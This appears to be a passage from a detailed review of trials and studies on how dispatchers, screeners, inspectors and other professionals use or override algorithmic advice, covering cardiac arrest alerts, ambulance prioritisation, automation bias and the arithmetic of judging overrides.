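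Ignoring some alerts was therefore reasonable, but that depends partly on whether the dispatcher checked them first. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann et al., 2022), co-written by two of the people behind the Copenhagen tool, describes a protocol in which the dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing before deciding whether to send anyone. The dispatcher may then dismiss the alert. Asking again takes a few seconds, and with an 18% chance of cardiac arrest, skipping the question is hard to justify unless the caller has just answered it. Not sending a physician is much easier to justify after a clear answer that the patient is awake and talking. The trial's main results do not distinguish dispatchers who checked and dismissed an alert from those who never checked.

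The false alerts were unsurprising. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* summarises an earlier Copenhagen study of 108,607 recorded calls, in which only 20.9% of the software's positive results were true. The study found the software more sensitive than dispatchers and about ten seconds faster, but it could not test how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

### Why the alerts changed so little

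Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers did not act on the alerts sooner, and considers poor training, lack of trust and the number of false alerts plausible reasons. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have taught dispatchers more about the tool.

The alert did not show which words had triggered it or how confident the model was, so dispatchers could not tell a probability barely over the threshold from near certainty. Amann and colleagues think this probably led dispatchers to trust their own judgement instead. Their evidence comes from four workshops with the tool's developers and outside experts, which are a good way to find possible explanations but not to choose between them. They also point out that if a tool gives no reasons, staff can trust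 it only because of evidence that it works, but a trial can produce that evidence only if staff already trust the tool enough to use it.

The conditions of the trial made it harder to build up that trust. The server was too small, and the software processed only about three-quarters of the 226,130 calls. It missed 15% of arrests, and it hid about half of its alerts for the experiment, which a tool in routine use would not do. Multiplying these rates together gives an alert in fewer than one in three arrests. Dispatchers could not tell whether the software was running unless an alert appeared, so they could not know whether the absence of an alert meant anything.

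Hildt notes that the software and dispatchers also tended to miss the same patients. The trial's figures fit this, since dispatchers recognised over 90% of the arrests that the software flagged but only 77.5% of all arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later study of the software's errors, in which missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. All of these can mislead a dispatcher too. The software adds less when it misses the same calls as dispatchers, so its sensitivity overstates how much it can help.

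Copenhagen put the system into production in autumn 2020, according to Zicari and colleagues, a few months before the trial's results were published. In the later study of the system's errors, 17.1% of alerts were correct, about the same share as in the trial.

### Choosing who goes first in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested advice on a different decision in a trial called MADLAD. Suppose a nurse has judged that an elderly woman with a fever and a man with back pain each need an ambulance, but not urgently. When one ambulance comes free, someone must decide which patient gets it first. The trial covered such situations at two Swedish dispatch centres, Uppsala and Västmanland, between February 2021 and December 2024. Nearly nine in ten came from Uppsala, because Västmanland joined only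 in the last six months.

When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The software calculated a risk score for each patient, but the dispatcher saw the result only in randomly chosen cases. In those cases, a coloured marker appeared beside the patient with the highest score, and the dispatcher could click on it for more information. In every case, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

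The score combined four predictions: that the crew would find something abnormal in their first assessment, that they would drive the patient to hospital with lights and sirens, that they would give treatment on the way, and that the patient would be admitted to hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days. The first counted most. The model based these predictions on the patient's age and gender, the type of call, the answers to the nurse's scripted questions, and the words in the nurse's notes.

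The researchers judged the decisions by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance services calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients' scores were equal.

The analysis covered 1,245 situations. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases when they saw the marker and in 62.5% when they did not. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the marker (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, *p* = 0.047). The marker led to one more correct choice in about every 17 situations.

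These percentages overstate performance because there were usually only two patients to choose between and ties counted as correct. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Experienced dispatchers conferring with nurses were about 7 points better than chance, or about 13 points better with the marker. It is evidently very difficult for both people and software to judge from a telephone call which of two fairly stable patients is sicker.

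Dispatchers gave the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of cases. In the control group, dispatchers who did not see the score chose the same patient in 54.0% of cases. Displaying the score therefore changed the choice in roughly 27 of every 100 cases, but the number of correct choices rose by only about 6. Many of the changes must have been between patients with equal NEWS, or have replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. A compliance rate alone is little evidence of the software's influence, because dispatchers might have chosen the same patient anyway. To measure that influence, an agency also needs some cases in which the software records its recommendation without showing it.

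Dispatchers also decided faster with the marker. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 to 96 seconds. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the trial does not show whether dispatchers were faster because they were surer of the choice or because they discussed it less with the nurses.

### Showing how confident the model is

Unlike the Copenhagen alert, the Swedish display showed how confident the model was in its choice. The marker was red if confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The researchers set the boundary using pilot data so that about half of cases would fall on each side.

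The colours were a useful guide to whether the advice was right. The marked patient was a correct choice in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases. The researchers could check this even when the dispatcher had sent the ambulance to somebody else, by looking at whether the marked patient had the highest NEWS. Yet dispatchers followed the advice almost equally often, in 81.7% of high-confidence cases and 80.3% of low-confidence cases.

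Spangler and colleagues also estimated how well other ways of using the advice would have worked in the cases where dispatchers saw it:

| Who decides | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Dispatchers, as actually happened | 68.3% |
| The software in every case | 72.2% |
| The software when confidence was high, dispatchers when it was low | 71.8% |

Always following the software would have added 3.9 points, and following it only when its confidence was high would have added 3.5. So nearly all of the loss came from dispatchers rejecting high-confidence advice. In low-confidence cases, their decisions were about as good as the software's, but they had seen its advice and usually followed it. The 71.8% therefore does not show how dispatchers would have done if the software had given advice only when its confidence was high.

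Dispatchers also had good reason to follow most of the low-confidence advice, because it was correct 67.4% of the time, more often than the choices of dispatchers who saw no marker. "Low confidence" meant only that the model's confidence was lower than in the other half of cases. Dispatchers under-used the red marker, but they were using the orange one sensibly if they took it as a reason to look again and then usually agreed with the advice.

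One possible reason is a lack of feedback. The trial's paper does not describe dispatchers being told whether the marked patient turned out to be the sickest, and without that they could hardly have learned that red marks were right four times in five. Another is that red and orange are similar colours, and in an emergency centre red may suggest an urgent patient more readily than a confident model. The trial did not test either explanation. It tested one design in two centres, and a percentage or a plainly worded label might work better. Still, it is direct evidence that showing dispatchers a useful measure of confidence does not by itself make them use it.

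The estimate for full compliance also doesn't justify taking the decision away from dispatchers. The researchers had not planned that analysis before the trial, and it counts overrides as errors when dispatchers made them for reasons NEWS does not capture. A broken hip, for example, can be extremely painful without much effect on vital signs. Compared with dispatchers, the model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty or infection, which often affect the vital signs that NEWS measures. It also tended to favour general calls about elderly patients. Even under full compliance, the advice would have sent the first ambulance to the wrong patient in 27.8% of situations.

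### How reliable the Swedish result is

The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The researchers planned to analyse 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to form part of a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but it left the trial with less power to detect an effect. About 4% to 5% of the values for each vital sign were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates that involve random draws. They report that changing the starting number for those draws could change whether the main result was statistically significant. The effect is probably positive and small, and little weight should be given to *p* falling just below 0.05.

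Some dispatchers also seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. Dispatchers pressed the button for 1,845 situations, and in 350 of these they made another comparison that included the same patients before any ambulance left. Of these 350 situations, 200 had started in the group without the marker, compared with the 175 or so expected if the group made no difference. The researchers had expected such attempts and programmed the software to keep the same patients in the same group, but adding another patient could produce a new draw. In the end, 660 situations were in the group with the marker and 585 in the group without it.

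The researchers excluded the repeated comparisons and think bias is unlikely because the patients in the two groups were similar. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, but have only "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial. The direction of any bias is unclear. If dispatchers tried again mainly when the choice was difficult, the exclusions removed some of the hardest cases from the group without the marker, and the trial would understate the benefit. Dispatchers who pressed the button again in the hope of seeing a recommendation were willing to take the software's help.

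Using NEWS as the outcome somewhat favours the model, because the researchers weighted its four predictions so that the combined score would behave like NEWS. NEWS is still a fairer test than the four predicted outcomes would have been, because the model did not predict NEWS itself. A second measure, based on those four outcomes, gave a similar result at the first centre (69.6% correct with the marker, 63.0% without it). The average difference in NEWS between the patient served first and those who waited was also larger with the marker, but not significantly (*p* = 0.086). None of these measures shows whether any patient recovered better because the ambulance came sooner.

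Over nearly four years, the researchers found no clear change in how often dispatchers followed the advice. The estimated odds of following it fell by 2% a month (*p* = 0.07), which may be chance. If the decline were real, the odds would fall by about a fifth each year, enough to justify a centre measuring compliance beyond the first few months.

### Comparing the two trials

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
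|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this patient in cardiac arrest? | Which waiting patient gets the next ambulance? |
| When advice appeared | Unprompted, during the conversation | When the dispatcher pressed a button |
| How often it was right | About 18% of alerts | 72.2% of markers, counting ties |
| Result of following wrong advice | An unnecessary emergency response | A sicker patient waits longer |
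| Cases in the main result | Only real arrests that the software flagged | Situations with right or wrong advice |
| Correct decisions with and without advice | 93.1% and 90.5% | 68.3% and 62.5% |

Swedish dispatchers had several reasons to be more receptive than those in Copenhagen. They asked for the advice when they had to choose a patient, and choosing the marked one used no more ambulances than choosing another. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, was usually false, and could commit two vehicles. Swedish dispatchers also had much more to gain from advice, because their own choices were only slightly better than chance, while Copenhagen dispatchers already recognised nearly all the arrests in question.

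These differences fit the results, but two trials cannot show which of them mattered. The Swedish dispatchers had already set aside cases that distance, cold weather or staff at the scene would decide. In those cases, a dispatcher has information that the model lacks, so if the marker appeared in every situation, dispatchers would probably follow it less often, and rightly so.

The trials also differ in how they score responses to wrong advice. The main result in Copenhagen leaves out the false alerts, so a dispatcher who believed every alert, including the false ones, would have had a perfect score. In Sweden, following a wrong marker counted against the dispatcher, which makes that trial a better test of whether people and software together decide well. Neither trial was designed to measure how readily staff accept wrong advice.

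Spangler and colleagues conclude from both trials that it is important to understand how to build trust in such tools. This is a reasonable aim for the Swedish tool, particularly when the marker is red. In Copenhagen, if dispatchers had trusted the tool more but it had been no more accurate, they would have sent many more crews to people who were not in cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues also recommend improving the model's specificity, which seems the better place to start.

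### Newer research

No later randomised trial has settled these questions. Lee and colleagues searched six databases up to 8 August 2026 for studies of AI in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch. They found 18, of which only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Eleven of the others developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of those checked the model on independent data from elsewhere. The review excluded preprints and conference papers and used English search terms, so it may have missed a recent trial.

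Both trials also used models much simpler than today's. The Swedish model mainly counted words and answers, and the Copenhagen model was trained on calls from 2014. Large language models may well be more accurate, but few published studies have tested them on dispatch decisions, and most of those used simulated cases. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, GPT-4o Mini, a small and now outdated model from OpenAI, was used to choose which ambulance request should come first. Its choices matched those of paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. That suggests the disagreements were concentrated in difficult cases, where a dispatcher would most want advice.

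UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a study that used 12 real 911 calls to compare an AI system's CPR instructions with those dispatchers had given. The study did not test whether dispatchers take advice. If such a system talked directly to the caller, whether the dispatcher follows advice would matter less, but the dispatcher might also have less chance to notice a mistake.

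Stroke recognition has the same problem with rare events as the cardiac arrest alerts. The review *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* describes software that raised sensitivity from 52.7% to 63.0% and the positive predictive value from 17.1% to 24.9%. Even then, three in four positive results would be false.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on 2,980 past calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. The model combines the call transcript with the patient's medical history and prescriptions, which operators there cannot easily look up. Its sensitivity was 81.0% and its specificity 79.6%. It identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, and ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 cases where operators had wrongly suspected it.

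However, strokes accounted for 23% of the calls in that test and are far rarer on a real shift. Bergen had about 650 diagnosed strokes a year in 2018 and 2019, and its centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, so at most about 1.2% of calls would concern a stroke. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value below 5%, with more than 20 false alerts for each true one. The researchers have not yet adjusted the model's threshold for use in a dispatch centre or tested whether operators would act on its alerts.

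## When do operators accept advice that is wrong?

To measure how often operators accept wrong advice, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong, and they cannot ethically show those to a dispatcher who has a patient on the line. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials were not designed to measure this, so the evidence comes from simulators, other professions, and a county in Pennsylvania where a technical fault produced wrong recommendations.

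Following a wrong recommendation can reasonably be called automation bias, or over-reliance, only if the operator had, or could easily have found, information that contradicted it. A dispatcher who sends the highlighted ambulance and then learns that a bridge closed two minutes earlier had no reason to reject the recommendation.

### Students on a simulated flight

Much of the field builds on an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what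 to do.

The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did, so any student who checked them could tell when the aid was wrong.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

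Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as an alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
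| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and might never notice the new errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the same combination of higher accuracy and new errors among physicians using current AI.

Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it fails. It reduced the students' correct responses by about one for every two events where it failed, and increased them by about one for every eight events where it worked. If they kept responding in the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. People would probably rely less on an aid that failed that often. A dispatch centre would also give some errors more weight than others, since missing one cardiac arrest matters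 more than responding slowly to several noise complaints.

The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so an inflated view of its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that many had stopped checking the gauges.

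Skitka's group then tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a second person made no difference to either kind of error, although that person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

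Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this and related research and attributed the acceptance of wrong advice mainly to how people divide their attention. People usually monitor an automated task adequately when it is their only task. When other tasks compete for their attention, they give less of it to the one the machine seems to be handling. Some people follow the aid even after looking at a reading that contradicts it, because they don't take the reading in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners make these errors, as do both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent them.

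The conclusion about training is a little too strong if "prevent" means "reduce". Students who received Skitka's explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than two in five. A centre that relies on a training session about automation bias should expect most of the problem to remain.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that estimates, from public records, how likely the children are to come back to the agency's attention or to be removed from home. It displays a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software also labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener needs a supervisor's approval to close such a call without an investigation.

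For a time, some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the software should have displayed and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since screeners had no choice about those.

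The screeners used the scores. The county kept investigating about 45% of reports, but more of those investigations involved families with high scores. Among reports that warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The visits to families supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

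Screeners less often caught errors that made a score too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they distinguished the two only slightly. Some of the families in the mislabelled reports may have needed an investigation anyway. The fault usually changed scores only a little, so many of these reports were probably just below the threshold, and the "true" score is only a prediction. Having to ask a supervisor also gave screeners a reason to accept a label they doubted.

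De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the screeners had information besides the score. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history when the software was counting it as zero. They also had time to read the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. A screener hired later, who has always had a score to start from, might do worse.

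The cause of the errors probably also made them easier to catch. Scores came out too low mainly because the software had overlooked something in the family's history, which a screener could see by opening the file. This may explain why, among reports that deserved the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or far too low, even though introducing the software had raised that share overall. If a model instead weighed correct information badly, there would be no missing information for a screener to notice.

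The study was retrospective and the fault didn't affect families at random, so it cannot prove that access to the records caused the good decisions. It is still some of the best evidence available on public officials, because the decisions were real and nobody knew they were part of a test.

### Following advice that fits an existing view

Officials may also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches what they already believe, such as a stereotype about a group, and discounting it otherwise. Suppose a call-taker assumes that calls from a certain hostel are about drunkenness. They may accept a low priority for those calls without checking it, but question the same priority for a call from a quiet suburb. The overall override rate could look normal even though nobody checked the calls from the hostel.

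*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for selective adherence and automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

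This result shows only that people did not defer to the algorithm more than to colleagues. They could still be accepting bad advice from both. To judge whether a person will catch the software's mistakes, an agency needs to know how often people follow wrong advice.

In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. The difference by ethnicity did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment ran shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If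 so, that alertness might fade as memory of the scandal does. The experiment could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that civil servants behave differently from the earlier participants.

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise evidence from American courts suggesting that officials accept advice unevenly in real cases. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence for a violent offence, and judges were more likely to follow the mistaken recommendation when it was too short than when it was too long. In Allegheny County, however, the researchers found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the mandatory label widened racial gaps or varied with neighbourhood poverty.

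### Newer experiments

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 used AI closer to what centres are now buying, but none of their participants were dispatchers. Most were doctors, tutors, military cadets or people recruited online.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered questions with help from a large language model and reported how much they trusted it. Those with the most trust followed its wrong advice 56.4% of the time, while those with the least trust failed to follow its right advice 65.1% of the time. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studied a chatbot for looking up information, people who trusted chatbots more got better results when its first answer was right and worse results when it was wrong. Changing staff's general trust in AI would therefore probably reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Staff do better when they trust the tool more in the cases where it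 is right, which the Swedish dispatchers barely did even with coloured markers.

Expertise offers only limited protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI label was wrong, the tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and the online participants in 76%. Some would have erred without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

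Pathologists resisted wrong advice far better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of tissue samples. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and in 12 of those, or about 10%, a pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. This rate is a better measure of the pathologists' oversight than the share of all readings, 0.2%, which would be low with any accurate model even if nobody checked it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports another experiment with pathology images, in which participants abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

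*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. It also describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Apparently, physicians can both accept wrong advice and fail to benefit from good advice.

The closest recent evidence on officials comes from a randomised trial of a chatbot for social services caseworkers. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), the chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate, but it remained unclear how they should best combine its answers with their own judgement.

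Comparing the rates from these studies directly would be a mistake, because they count different things:

| People | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a simulated flight | Wrong instructions that they followed | 65% |
| Screeners in Allegheny County | Wrong mandatory labels that led to an investigation | 57% |
| Users with high trust in a language model | Wrong advice that they followed | 56% |
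| Tutors with AI labels | Wrong answers when the label was wrong | 66% |
| Pathologists reading lung tissue | Wrong predictions that made a reading worse | 10% |

The last row counts only the harm the software added. The tutors' row also includes mistakes they would have made anyway, and the Allegheny row includes families who may have needed a visit. Even allowing for this, the pathologists seem to have done much better than the students.

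### Why some people catch the errors

The people who caught errors in these studies could reach a judgement without the software. Pathologists have the tissue in front of them and can make a diagnosis before considering the software's. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's file. Specialist dispatchers in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) similarly thought that oversight is meaningful only if the person has been able to review the information from the call. A dispatcher who sees only an incident code has very little of this information, and the London allocators of October 1992 had almost none.

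Operators can accept wrong advice even when they have the information to detect the error. The students followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions despite having perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen. They also had to operate a joystick, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that over-reliance grows when other work competes for attention.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors worse. Dispatchers face short deadlines and handle several tasks at once, so the Allegheny study, which took place in calm conditions, is probably a poor guide to a busy night shift.

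Operators also seem less likely to accept wrong advice when they know and care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and earn more by finishing quickly. The studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. A count of thirteen studies is crude, and professional pilots have shown automation bias in simulators, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply a 60% or 70% error rate from an online experiment to trained dispatchers.

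People who rarely change their answers after receiving advice are less likely to accept wrong advice, but they also take less of the right advice, so a low rate of changed answers does not by itself show good judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, changed their answers after advice much less often than members of the public did. They also responded more to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a person or an AI. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain this, but did not test it.

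People also accept more wrong advice when rejecting it takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. On many dispatch screens, accepting the proposed ambulance takes one key, while choosing another may take a search, a menu and a typed reason.

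The last condition is how often the aid has been right. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research which found that people rely less on software after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Operators of a highly reliable system see few mistakes, so they are less prepared for the ones it does make.

This does not make a more accurate system worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dispatcher receives 60 recommendations in a shift. One system is wrong one time in 10, and the dispatcher, who is used to its errors, accepts only 20% of them. Another is wrong one time in 200, and the dispatcher accepts 80% of its errors:

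| | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per shift | 6 | 0.3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 4.8 | 0.06 |

Callers are better off with the second system, even though the dispatcher oversees it much less effectively. But the dispatcher now catches only one error about every 17 shifts. If the software suddenly got worse, as Allegheny's did, the centre would be relying on a dispatcher with almost no recent practice in noticing errors.

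## Do overrides improve decisions, and how can an agency measure it?

Overrides improve decisions only if operators correct more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and two dispatchers each override 100:

| | First dispatcher | Second dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations at the start | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 | 20 |
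| Right recommendations spoiled | 20 | 80 |
| Right decisions at the end | 960 | 840 |

The first dispatcher cut the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 40, and the second raised it from 100 to 160. Both have an override rate of 10%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think they worked alike.

The second dispatcher finds errors twice as often as chance but still makes the results worse. Someone who overrode 100 recommendations at random would hit about 10 wrong ones. To break even, half of a dispatcher's overrides must correct an error, which is five times the chance rate when the software is right nine times in ten. Breaking even gets harder as the software improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, 100 overrides would do harm even if they corrected all 10.

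This count treats all errors as equally serious. If the benefit of correcting an error is *v* times the harm of overriding a right recommendation, overrides do more good than harm when more than 1/(1 + *v*) of them correct an error. The second dispatcher's overrides would therefore be worthwhile if *v* were greater than 4. The count also assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to a right decision, but a dispatcher may reject a badly placed ambulance and choose another that is no nearer.

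In the Swedish trial, dispatchers' overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, since following the software every time would have raised the share of correct choices by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

### Boston's restaurant inspections

Boston aims to inspect each restaurant at least twice a year but has too few inspectors to do so, so inspectors choose which restaurants to visit first. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot in February and March 2016 in which the city compared three ways of choosing. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own area. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations. A more elaborate model combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp.

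About every two weeks, each inspector received a single list that mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings in random order. The city asked inspectors to work down the list. The inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants to their picks, but the city didn't tell them that an algorithm had chosen the additions.

The researchers weighted violations by severity, from 1 point for a minor building defect to 5 for a violation that risked food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that inspectors had ranked highly averaged about 8.2 points. Those that the algorithms had ranked highly averaged 4.0 to 4.5 points more, roughly 50% higher. The simple algorithm did almost as well as the elaborate one, although the pilot was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

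Yet inspectors visited 61% of their own top picks and only 31% to 32% of the algorithms'. Limited time alone doesn't explain the gap. Inspectors had time for only about a third of the listed restaurants, but the list was in random order, so an inspector who started at the top would have visited about the same share from each ranking.

A later draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, allows an estimate of the resulting loss. It reports separately on the restaurants that only one method had picked, which inspectors visited 228 times. If they had spread those visits evenly, about 37 would have moved from their own picks to the algorithms'. Inspectors would have found about 5 more points on each of these, raising the total by about 10%. The gain is modest because more than half of the restaurants were the inspectors' own picks, so even perfect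 compliance with the list would have meant following the algorithms only part of the time. The estimate assumes that the restaurants nobody visited were as bad as the ones inspectors visited.

Inspectors may have had good reasons to deviate. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 draft that inspectors may have had aims other than finding violations, such as fairness. The algorithms were more likely to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments are wary of targeting. An inspector who passed over some of these restaurants could have been avoiding a pattern of visits that would look discriminatory.

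When city staff asked afterwards, the inspectors most often mentioned distance. The later draft tested that explanation and several others:

- **Distance.** Inspectors often had an unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' picks closer to them than the one they went to next.
- **Overdue visits.** The inspectors' picks had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 and 153 for the algorithms' picks, a difference that could easily be chance.
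- **Severity.** The algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity.
- **Popularity.** Inspectors did not favour restaurants with more Yelp reviews, where a violation might affect more people.

These checks did not cover fairness, which remains untested as a defence of the inspectors. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider other objectives, but did not improve outcomes by doing so.

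The inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants the inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. The other differences were small, and the researchers treat this explanation as suggestive.

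Violation counts are also an imperfect measure of how well restaurants were chosen for inspection, because they depend on who inspects and when. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than an inspector making a second visit. Inspectors also cite fewer violations at each successive stop in a day, according to *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018). The effect Jin and Lee found is too small to explain a 50% gap, but it could easily hide a real 10% gap or create a false one. An algorithm trained on past violations may also partly learn which restaurants have had strict inspectors.

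Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all of those left inspectors considerable authority. One manager quoted in the later draft gave a good reason for this. Restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, and software might not take that into account, although a department could give it the baseball calendar. At another department, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations. Boston explored targeting for a few more years and then went back to its old system.

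### Good and bad overrides by judges

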